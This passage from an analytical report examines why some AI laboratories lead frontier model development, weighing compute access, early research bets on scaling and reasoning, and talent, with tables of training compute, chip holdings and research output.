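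| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 37 billion active per token | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
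| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Google trained Meena a few months before GPT-3 came out, using about half as much compute. Meena was a small model trained repeatedly on the same conversations. By DeepMind's later scaling rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 36 billion parameters on 720 billion tokens, roughly 12 times the 61 billion tokens in Meena's training set. Google could have collected that much text from the web, so it wasn't a lack of data or compute that kept it from building something like GPT-3 first.

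The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known run on its list, Grok 4, took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. A developer that could match OpenAI's compute in 2020 might have had far too few chips to do so by 2025.

### How laboratories without data centres got chips

When OpenAI started, many researchers thought good ideas mattered much more than computers. In February 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to co-founder Elon Musk that large clusters of chips were worth having but played "a less important role". By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published in response to Musk's lawsuit, he explained that researchers had recently learned to link hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) to run one big experiment quickly. Before that, a large company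 could use its chips only to run more experiments at once, so a university could compete with Google.

This helps explain why the 2016 forecasters said so little about compute. A company with 100,000 chips couldn't train a much bigger model than a company with a few hundred, because nobody knew how to use all 100,000 on one model.

In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain team had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and expected them to cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for the next year. His figures for Google and Facebook were guesses in a message arguing for more money, so they may be too high.

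OpenAI was a charity that relied on donations and cheap cloud computing. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million over three years, on the condition that OpenAI promote Microsoft's cloud. Musk wrote that the offer made him nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition.

By the end of 2017, OpenAI's founders had agreed that donations wouldn't be enough but had fallen out over who would control a for-profit company. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he told the others that they had no chance of mattering relative to Google without a dramatic change, and that even several hundred million dollars would be too little. He said OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

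Musk was right about how much money OpenAI needed but wrong that it couldn't raise it. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money while capping their profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. By May 2020 Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

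In a deal like this, a cloud company buys shares in a laboratory, which spends much of the money renting the cloud company's chips. The laboratory gets computing power without building data centres, while the cloud company gets a large customer and a share of any success. The cloud company can also improve its chips and software by working with a demanding user.

In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates an email titled "Thoughts on OpenAI", which became public in 2024 in the government's antitrust case against Google. Scott was struck by the "scale of their ambition" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss some of their earlier work, Fortune (2024) reported. Microsoft had very good machine-learning people in Bing and in its speech and vision teams, but its deep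 learning groups were small and had limited ambitions. Even with more resources, those groups would first have to learn how to use them at scale, according to Thurrott's *Fear of Google Pushed Microsoft to OpenAI Partnership*. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer as the reason "why I want us to do this", OODA Loop (2024) reported.

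An email from Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, is some of the best evidence from inside a presumed leader against the 2016 argument that data-rich companies would lead AI. Microsoft had search logs, a huge cloud business and plenty of money, but Scott still thought it would be years behind on scale. The published email is heavily redacted, so we don't know what else he blamed.

Anthropic made similar deals with two presumed leaders. Google invested in early 2023 and has since rented it TPUs. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake, and doubled that commitment in November 2024. Anthropic made Amazon its main provider of computing for training, and uses Amazon's own Trainium chips. By the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana gave Anthropic the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most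 AI compute (yet)* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic signed further deals with both companies for several gigawatts of capacity.

Startups could rent compute, but not user data such as Facebook's record of who is friends with whom, which the company could keep to itself. Cloud companies make their money by renting out chips, so their spending on data centres also equipped their competitors.

### Companies with many chips that still trailed

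Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show little connection between owning chips and leading in frontier models. The last column gives the standing on the Intelligence Index in late 2026.

| Company | H100 equivalents owned | Used by its own frontier laboratory (90% range) | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Very few | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 62 |
| Google | About 5 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 61 |
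| Anthropic | Very few | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 65 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 50 or lower |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Most of what it uses | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Outside the top six |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 7 million | Unknown | None near the top |

The last row is calculated from Epoch AI's estimate that the five largest American owners hold 71 percent of the world's total of about 20 million H100 equivalents. Subtracting Google and Meta leaves about 7 million for the other three. Two presumed leaders, Amazon and Microsoft, therefore owned several million between them, yet in frontier models they trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, which owned almost none.

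The number of chips a laboratory can use is a much better guide to its place in the index. The three laboratories with the most chips also hold the top three places. But the estimated ranges are wide enough that Meta's laboratory might have had more than Anthropic. The estimates also include the chips used to answer customers' questions, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A laboratory with a popular model needs more of these chips, so the relationship is partly due to success leading to more compute.

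Companies that own chips often have other profitable uses for them. Epoch AI reports that outside analysts thought Meta used about half of its AI computing in mid-2025 to choose posts and adverts for its users. Meta's user data is most valuable for this work, so the data may have held Meta back slightly by making it profitable to use chips for something other than training general-purpose models. Epoch AI presumes that the internal laboratories at Amazon and Microsoft use much less compute than Google's and Meta's. If so, the example of Amazon and Microsoft shows that owning chips isn't enough to lead in frontier models, but not whether giving their researchers a great many chips would have been enough.

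xAI used perhaps three times as much compute on Grok 4 as Anthropic did on Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Even so, reviewers didn't find Grok 4 markedly better, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some suspect it lacked improvements to the training method that other companies had found through many smaller experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A company that puts nearly all its compute into one run may not find out in time that its training method is poor. Meta also did a huge run for Behemoth, a model it abandoned.

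### Whether a developer can do without many chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that needed very little compute. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted exports in 2022.

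The figure is believable. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over the chip-hours, that is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second, a reasonable speed for an H800. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three to twelve times as much.

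The $5.6 million is the price of one training run. DeepSeek's report says that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, the algorithms and the data. It also excludes salaries and assumes a rental price for the chips, although DeepSeek owned them. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the American export restrictions. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which would cost well over a billion dollars with their servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that number. Still, a company needs far more than $5.6 million to repeat what DeepSeek did, unless it already knows how to design and train such a model.

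DeepSeek came close to the frontier in early 2025 with a fraction of its American competitors' compute, but it hasn't stayed there. V4.1 Flash, a smaller DeepSeek model built for speed, scores 32 on the index, while the leader scores 65. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. It isn't clear how far Chinese chips have since replaced Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether DeepSeek trained V4, released in April 2026, on Huawei's hardware.

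A Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the compute gap between China and the United States. In Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite pictures and estimated how much heat they could remove. From this they calculated that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four seemed to be running. Using Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips. The total is 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000.

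Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100 equivalents, which is less than Epoch AI's central estimate for Anthropic alone. This total excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

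A lack of compute is a serious explanation for why Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent trail the American leaders. But it can't explain why they don't all lead the Chinese startups, which face the same restrictions, or why Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Amazon's Ergo on public benchmarks even though Amazon has far more chips.

### Whether compute could have predicted the leaders

A 2017 ranking of companies by their chips, using Sutskever's estimates, would have put Google first and Facebook far ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic didn't exist yet. A forecast based on that ranking would have been right about Google, as the forecast from user data was, but would have missed OpenAI and Anthropic.

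Both favourites had enough chips to attempt a model like GPT-3. Facebook's laboratory may have had more GPUs in 2017 than the 10,000 in the machine that Microsoft built for OpenAI three years later, though the later chips were much faster. If 20,000 of the older chips had each managed 5 × 10¹² useful operations a second, they could in theory have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks. In practice, Facebook would have had to link them all to train one model, and Sutskever regarded it as a notable achievement that Facebook had done so with 256 GPUs. But Facebook had three years to learn how to link more, and by 2020 it could certainly have paid for a model like GPT-3.

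By 2023, compute was a much better predictor. That August, *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) listed the organizations that would have the most computing power per researcher: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta. The list includes all three of today's frontier developers, as well as Meta, which has come close since. Patel and Nishball also correctly predicted that companies with only a few thousand chips, such as Hugging Face and Databricks, would be unable to compete. But they were writing nine months after ChatGPT's release, when investors already had a good idea of whom to back.

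The order of events at OpenAI suggests that compute mostly followed success. Microsoft made its first large investment five months after GPT-2 and more than three years before ChatGPT. Microsoft was paying for research results and ambition, since OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. The money bought the chips for GPT-3, whose much greater success attracted more money. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

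Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled to about $6 billion in the next quarter. Part of that spending went to a competitor, xAI. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built to train Grok, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

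## Research bets: who committed to large language models, and when

Google had the chips, text and researchers to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI, but did not. One explanation is that OpenAI committed to large language models before anyone knew how well they would work.

A research bet is a decision to put a large share of an organization's people and compute behind one unproven technical direction. Its size depends on what the organization would lose if the direction failed. An organization can publish an idea while risking very little. In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, which lets engineers spread the work over many chips. Their largest version took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs. OpenAI then used the design for every GPT model.

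Even GPT-3 was affordable for a large company. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) put its computing cost at about $5 million. Branwen also pointed out that GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go.

### What each laboratory was building

The dates below are for publication or announcement unless the table gives another event.

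| Group | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and Google's other researchers | Transformer (June 2017), BERT (October 2018), T5 (October 2019) | Meena (January 2020), a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, few of them active at once (January 2021), LaMDA chatbot (May 2021) |
| DeepMind | Go and chess programs (2017), first protein-folding win (December 2018), StarCraft II (2019) | AlphaFold 2 for proteins (November 2020), Gopher (December 2021) |
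| Facebook | Translation, vision, RoBERTa (July 2019) | BlenderBot chatbot (April 2020), speech and vision models that need few labels |
| Microsoft | Speech, translation and search; investment in OpenAI (July 2019) | Turing-NLG (February 2020), a 530-billion-parameter model with Nvidia (October 2021) |
| Amazon | Alexa's voice commands | Alexa's voice commands |
| IBM | Watson for hospitals and businesses, a debating system (June 2018) | Watson products for businesses |
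| Baidu | Speech, self-driving cars, ERNIE (2019) | ERNIE 3.0 (July 2021), a 260-billion-parameter version (December 2021) |
| OpenAI | The video game Dota 2 (2017–2019), a robot hand (2018–2019), GPT-1 (June 2018), GPT-2 (February 2019) | GPT-3 (May 2020), CLIP and the picture generator DALL-E (January 2021), Codex for programming (August 2021) |

Every company on this list worked on language. Google worked on it more than OpenAI did, but with a different purpose. It trained BERT by hiding about 15 percent of the words in a text and having the model guess them from the words on both sides. Given "Water ___ at 100 degrees", BERT learned to supply "boils". This training produces a good representation of what a sentence means, which suited Google well because its main product was search. By October 2019 it was using BERT to interpret search queries. But a model trained this way isn't much good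 at writing, which a chatbot has to do.

Scaling up was harder for IBM. Its Watson system, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined many separate programs that searched documents and scored possible answers, so there was no single model to make larger.

OpenAI reached GPT-3 in steps and risked very little at first. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that models of the time trained on one to eight GPUs.

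GPT-2 was about 13 times larger than GPT-1 and was trained on a much wider range of text. GPT-1 was trained mostly on fiction, and Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that getting better at predicting fiction didn't help much with other text. He said this changed when OpenAI trained on the web. When researchers gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, doing a crude statistical regression it hadn't been trained to do.

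GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI could estimate the model's loss in advance from the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in January 2020, but not what the model would be able to do. Branwen, an enthusiast for large models, had expected OpenAI to stop closer to 100 billion parameters, because results from Meena, T5 and Turing-NLG suggested that the gains from scale were beginning to shrink.

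OpenAI risked more than the money it spent on computing. It had stopped being purely a charity in 2019, largely to pay for compute. If making models larger had stopped improving them, it would have had investors and an expensive cloud contract but little to sell.

### Baidu measured scaling first

Baidu had evidence for scaling more than two years before Kaplan and colleagues published theirs. Around 2014, engineers at its Silicon Valley laboratory were rebuilding the voice search in Baidu's app with deep learning. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the team, varied the system's settings systematically and found that accuracy improved along a smooth curve as the model and the number of recordings grew. Greg Diamos, who later led a group of about 40 researchers there, gives this account in Connected Social Media's *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer*. Diamos made testing the curve the group's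 next project, and they spent about a year looking for a case where it failed.

Hestness and colleagues, including Diamos, published the result in December 2017. They tested translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. For a model of fixed size, the error followed

ε(m) = α × m^β + γ

Here ε is the error, m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the model, β is a negative exponent, and γ is the error that remains once the model is too small to learn more. With more data, the error of a fixed model therefore falls for a while and then levels off. When the researchers chose the best model size for each amount of data, the error levelled off much later. A developer has to keep enlarging the model to keep benefiting from more data.

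The curve applied only within a range of dataset sizes. Image models trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did no better than guessing. None of the real tasks tested had yet reached the upper limit, where more data no longer reduces errors.

For language, they trained models on 0.1 to 40 percent of a public collection of about a billion words. The last column below is calculated from the published exponents.

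| Task | What the researchers measured | Exponent | Cut from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 19% |
| Recognizing speech | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% |
| Recognizing images | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 51% |

The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it helps to explain why Baidu didn't bet on language models. Ten times the data halved the errors in speech and images, both of which Baidu could use immediately. In language it reduced the loss by only a seventh, and halving the loss would have taken roughly 39,000 times the data. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". They were correct, and to Baidu this must have looked like a reason to invest elsewhere.

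Baidu's researchers had also measured only how well their language models predicted text. The paper gave managers no reason to think that a model with a somewhat lower loss could answer questions or translate. OpenAI showed early signs of these abilities more than a year later with GPT-2, which was a transformer. Baidu's language models were older, recurrent types, which read one word after another and are harder to spread over many chips. Its largest experiments often ran out of GPU memory, and the longest runs took six weeks.

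Baidu had more than 600 million monthly mobile users in 2016, according to *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016). Its Silicon Valley laboratory was looking for technology that would affect at least 100 million people. Much of a Y Combinator podcast (2017) with the laboratory's director, Adam Coates, was about turning speech into text and text into speech. Language models were a component of the speech system, and Diamos compares their role to that of a spell check.

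Speech recognition also made it hard to see how far scaling could go. Amodei worked on it at Baidu from late 2014 and noticed that bigger models with more data kept doing better, but he told Lex Fridman that he didn't measure this precisely and had thought it might be a quirk of speech. A speech recognizer can't improve much once it transcribes every word correctly, whereas a language model has no such obvious limit because it can go on to harder text.

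Diamos says the group understood that they had found a repeatable recipe for intelligence, and credits Amodei with taking the idea to OpenAI. He said this in 2024, after ChatGPT had become famous, and misdated the paper to 2016 (Nutanix, 2024). Amodei had also left Baidu before the 2017 study, so he can only have taken the informal version with him. The paper's conclusions were more modest, and concerned debugging models, planning data collection and designing chips. But Diamos clearly did care about the result before it was fashionable. In *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters* (Diamos, 2019), a talk at an Nvidia conference, he was still representing Baidu and explaining why deep learning scales so predictably.

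Baidu eventually committed to large language models. Its first ERNIE model, in 2019, was related to BERT, and the December 2021 version had more parameters than GPT-3. In 2023 Baidu was the first of China's big technology companies to launch a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, but ByteDance's and Moonshot's chatbots soon became more popular (Fortune, 2025).

### Why Google and DeepMind did not build GPT-3

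In the months after GPT-3 came out, Branwen argued that Google's laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people but, unlike OpenAI, didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that once researchers have a simple design that works at any size, much more capable behaviour will emerge from making it larger and training it on more varied data, without anyone having to invent a separate mechanism for reasoning or planning.

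Branwen thought Google Brain was too practical to spend millions on such speculation, though it would try very large models where it could foresee a use, as in Google Translate. DeepMind was more ambitious, but it expected to find the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding the brain piece by piece, and it spent heavily on a piece only after it had shown promise. Because Google funded it, DeepMind did not need to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI had fewer people and less money, so it couldn't win by DeepMind's method and lost little by trying another. Branwen concluded that the competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions" and would not admit their mistake until it was too late.

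Some people who discussed this argument online in 2020 wondered whether Google, which had invented the transformer, had already trained such a model in secret. Others pointed out that Google Brain had taken only about half a year to build T5, which had 11 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and that the T5 team had concluded that size mattered. Still others said Google might be right to wait, since GPT-3 was expensive to run, it wasn't obvious what Google would use it for, and few people there could approve $15 million for an experiment. Branwen answered that better representations of text would be worth billions to Google's search and advertising business.

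The two laboratories' next steps support only part of Branwen's account. In October 2020, Branwen noted that, apart from GPT-3, no model that used all its parameters for every token had exceeded Turing-NLG's 17 billion. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, that November and December but didn't announce it for another year. A secret model therefore existed by the end of 2020, though not in the summer, when some people suspected one. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022.

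By 2022, Branwen agreed that both laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling. The wider industry was slower. *Is the scaling race finally on*, an essay from that spring, describes a year in which developers repeatedly replicated GPT-3 without going far beyond its size. DeepMind's Chinchilla results then showed that developers should have been adding training text instead of parameters.

Google's caution therefore delayed it by a couple of years, but it was still among the top three in 2026. One of its practical projects, mixtures of experts, also proved very valuable. DeepSeek and Meta later used the design in V3 and Llama 4, although Branwen had regarded Google's work on it as a distraction.

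Facebook had its own evidence for scaling by 2019. Its RoBERTa model was much the same as BERT but trained for longer on about ten times as much text, and it did considerably better. Yet Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, remained a prominent sceptic, and the company did not publish its copy of GPT-3 until May 2022.

Branwen also suggested that Chinese companies suffered from a version of "Dutch disease", in which one profitable industry draws resources away from others. On this account, surveillance and online shopping were so profitable that other research lacked resources. If so, user data may have held these companies back, as it perhaps did Meta.

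### Training models to reason

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12 percent.

OpenAI also found that the scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning. The pattern is roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, and Amodei says Anthropic sees it on many kinds of task. If going from 1 unit of training to 10 raises a score from 30 to 45, going from 10 to 100 would raise it to about 60. Like the pretraining curves, this gives developers a reason to spend more on training.

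Google had again published much of the groundwork for reasoning models. Its researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps, and DeepMind had more experience with reinforcement learning than any other lab. This time Google followed quickly, releasing an experimental reasoning model within about three months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February.

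OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, so its competitors had to work out most of the details themselves. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that one could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. Competitors likewise knew from o1's success that an answer existed, and by 2024 they had the people and chips to look for it.

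It's also unclear how much OpenAI staked on reasoning, because it hedged by training a much larger conventional model, GPT-4.5, in the same period. The reasoning work succeeded, but GPT-4.5 was expensive and only modestly better when it came out in February 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

People still disagree about whether this was the right direction. Patel, interviewing Amodei, raised an objection he associates with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. People learn to use a spreadsheet without billions of dollars of specially built exercises, so a model that needs them may lack the core of human learning. Amodei replied that the exercises aren't meant to cover every skill. He expects a broad range of them to produce general abilities, just as GPT-2 gained general abilities from a broad range of text after GPT-1 had gained only narrow ones from a narrow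 range. The fast progress since 2024 supports Amodei's view that the method works, but it can't show that no cheaper method exists.

### Anthropic and programming

Amodei told Patel he doubted that he would have predicted "the specific direction of code", although Anthropic's concentration on programming looks like a deliberate bet. OpenAI had worked on programming earlier. Its Codex model powered GitHub Copilot from 2021, and OpenAI stopped offering the original Codex models to developers in March 2023.

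Anthropic had reason to go further. It had far fewer consumers than OpenAI and earned most of its money from businesses, a focus that Dario Amodei explains in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Programming also suits reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the results. Models were improving quickly at programming, too. In November 2024, Amodei told Lex Fridman that the best scores on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, had risen from 3 or 4 percent to about 50 percent in ten months.

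When Anthropic released its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, it already had good evidence that the approach worked and was risking much less than OpenAI had with GPT-3. Its annualized revenue rose from about $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025. Those figures are for the whole company, but programmers were among its most enthusiastic customers.

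Amodei forecast the direction of AI progress in programming well but expected it a little too soon. He expected SWE-bench scores of about 90 percent within a year of that interview, and Anthropic's best model reached 81. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, which he says came true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* describes him as having been too aggressive about coding progress, or at least about how fast people would adopt it.

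### Foresight, luck and the number of attempts

People tend to remember having been sure of bets they won, and Amodei has given different dates for when he became convinced about large language models. He told Lex Fridman that the results of GPT-1, which he places in 2017, convinced him. In an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said it was GPT-2 in 2019. He told Patel that in 2019 he still thought it was "a 50/50 thing".

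These accounts are compatible if Amodei had the idea in 2017 and became confident later. He says he wrote a document that year called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever techniques matter little next to a few basics: the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, a goal that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. The hypothesis wasn't specific to language models and applied just as much to game-playing and robotics, both of which OpenAI was pursuing. According to the commentary on Patel's interview, Amodei probably didn't rewrite his views afterwards. Sutskever's emails from the summer of 2017, asking for thousands more GPUs, show that at least one colleague thought along similar lines.

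Nobody seems to have made a numerical forecast of GPT-3's abilities, and Branwen knew of none. Branwen's later analysis mistakenly has the loss halving between GPT-2 and GPT-3, because it measures GPT-2 in bits and GPT-3 in natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter. Believers in scaling were right in their hunch that it would keep working, but they did not know what abilities it would produce.

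The laboratories that made the winning bets also made others:

| Laboratory | Bet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Universe (December 2016), a platform for training agents on games and websites | Dropped |
| OpenAI | Dota 2 | Beat the world champions in April 2019, then ended |
| OpenAI | Robot hand | Solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019; OpenAI had closed the robotics team by 2021 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | Withdrawn from the developers' interface after five months |
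| DeepMind | StarCraft II | Outranked 99.8 percent of players in 2019, with no comparable general-purpose model to follow |
| Anthropic | Fully explaining how neural networks work | Changed course in 2026 |

Amodei told Fridman that the last project was a very long research bet, with no commercial use for its first three or four years. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the team would focus on safety work that can produce results within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven so difficult. Several of the abandoned projects still produced something useful. For example, OpenAI trained its Dota players with a reinforcement learning method called PPO, which it used again to train InstructGPT.

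If each research direction has an independent one-in-five chance of a breakthrough, a laboratory that tries four has a 59 percent chance of at least one success, and a laboratory that tries ten has an 89 percent chance. Luck and a few attempts could therefore explain OpenAI's success quite well. By the same reasoning, Google should have succeeded sooner, because it had many more researchers trying many more things. In a sense it did, since it had the transformer, BERT and T5 before OpenAI had GPT-3.

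The number of attempts doesn't explain what the companies did after their early successes. OpenAI had a modest success with GPT-2 and then built a model more than a hundred times larger, while Google had several such successes and spread its efforts. Sutskever, whom Branwen quotes, thought that by the 2010s the ideas, data and compute for deep learning already existed, and only the conviction that they would work together was missing. This may give too much credit to the people who had that conviction, since we hear little from those who were just as sure about something that failed. But it fits Baidu, where Diamos seems to have had the conviction while the company had other priorities.

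Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several had worked on GPT-3, so the two companies' successes aren't independent evidence that small, committed laboratories bet better than large ones. Even a well-informed observer could only partly judge which companies were committed. In October 2020, Branwen was right about OpenAI but too pessimistic about Google. He also dismissed Facebook's laboratory as irrelevant, a few years before its parent company began spending tens of billions of dollars on large language models.

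## Talent: who had the researchers and who kept them

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they believed in scaling and were among the few people in 2021 who knew how to train a very large model. Talent could therefore explain which companies lead, but companies can be strong in talent in different ways. Microsoft employed many AI researchers in 2016. OpenAI gathered some of the few people who would learn to train models on the scale of GPT-3. Anthropic has kept more of its staff than its competitors have.

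### Who employed the most researchers

In September 2016, Microsoft announced an AI group of more than 5,000 people (Microsoft, 2016). Mike Brown of Inverse reported from OpenAI's tax filing that it had 52 employees that year. Many people in Microsoft's group were building products, so the gap in researchers was smaller than the gap in headcount, but still very large.

Conference papers show a similar pattern. At the 2016 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, Google had 146 author affiliations and Microsoft had 56, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2016 Venue Overview*. The other six institutions in the top eight were American universities.

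Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, counted the AI papers that companies published between 2010 and mid-2023, and the citations each paper received in the year it came out and the next three years.

| Company | AI papers | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
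| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Among the companies compared, Microsoft published the most AI papers between 2010 and 2016, followed by IBM and then Google. Anthropic was too new to include. A forecast based on paper counts would therefore have put Microsoft and IBM ahead of Google, but neither is a frontier developer now. Citations per paper would have been a better guide, though OpenAI published so few papers that one or two famous ones could raise its average a lot.

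Google's researchers were also very good. Cottier and colleagues listed 26 inventions from company laboratories that were used in the ten largest publicly documented language models. Google, again excluding DeepMind, made 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. Their choice of inventions is somewhat arbitrary, as they admit, but Google's lead is large.

Google published these inventions, so competitors could use them without hiring the inventors. OpenAI built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 before any of the transformer's inventors worked there. Google DeepMind has since become more secretive. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, which the Financial Times first reported in April 2025.

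### How many people it took to copy GPT-3

Ben Cottier had earlier studied how long other organizations needed to build something like GPT-3, and what it cost them. His 2022 study, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, covers nine models, including GPT-3 itself. The closest copy was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022. Cottier estimated the following, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

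| | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | OPT-175B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

The core team means the people who, judging by the list of contributions in the model's paper, built and tested it. Better chips explain most of the fall in the price of the final run. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 is more than twice Branwen's $5 million, which is at the bottom of the range.

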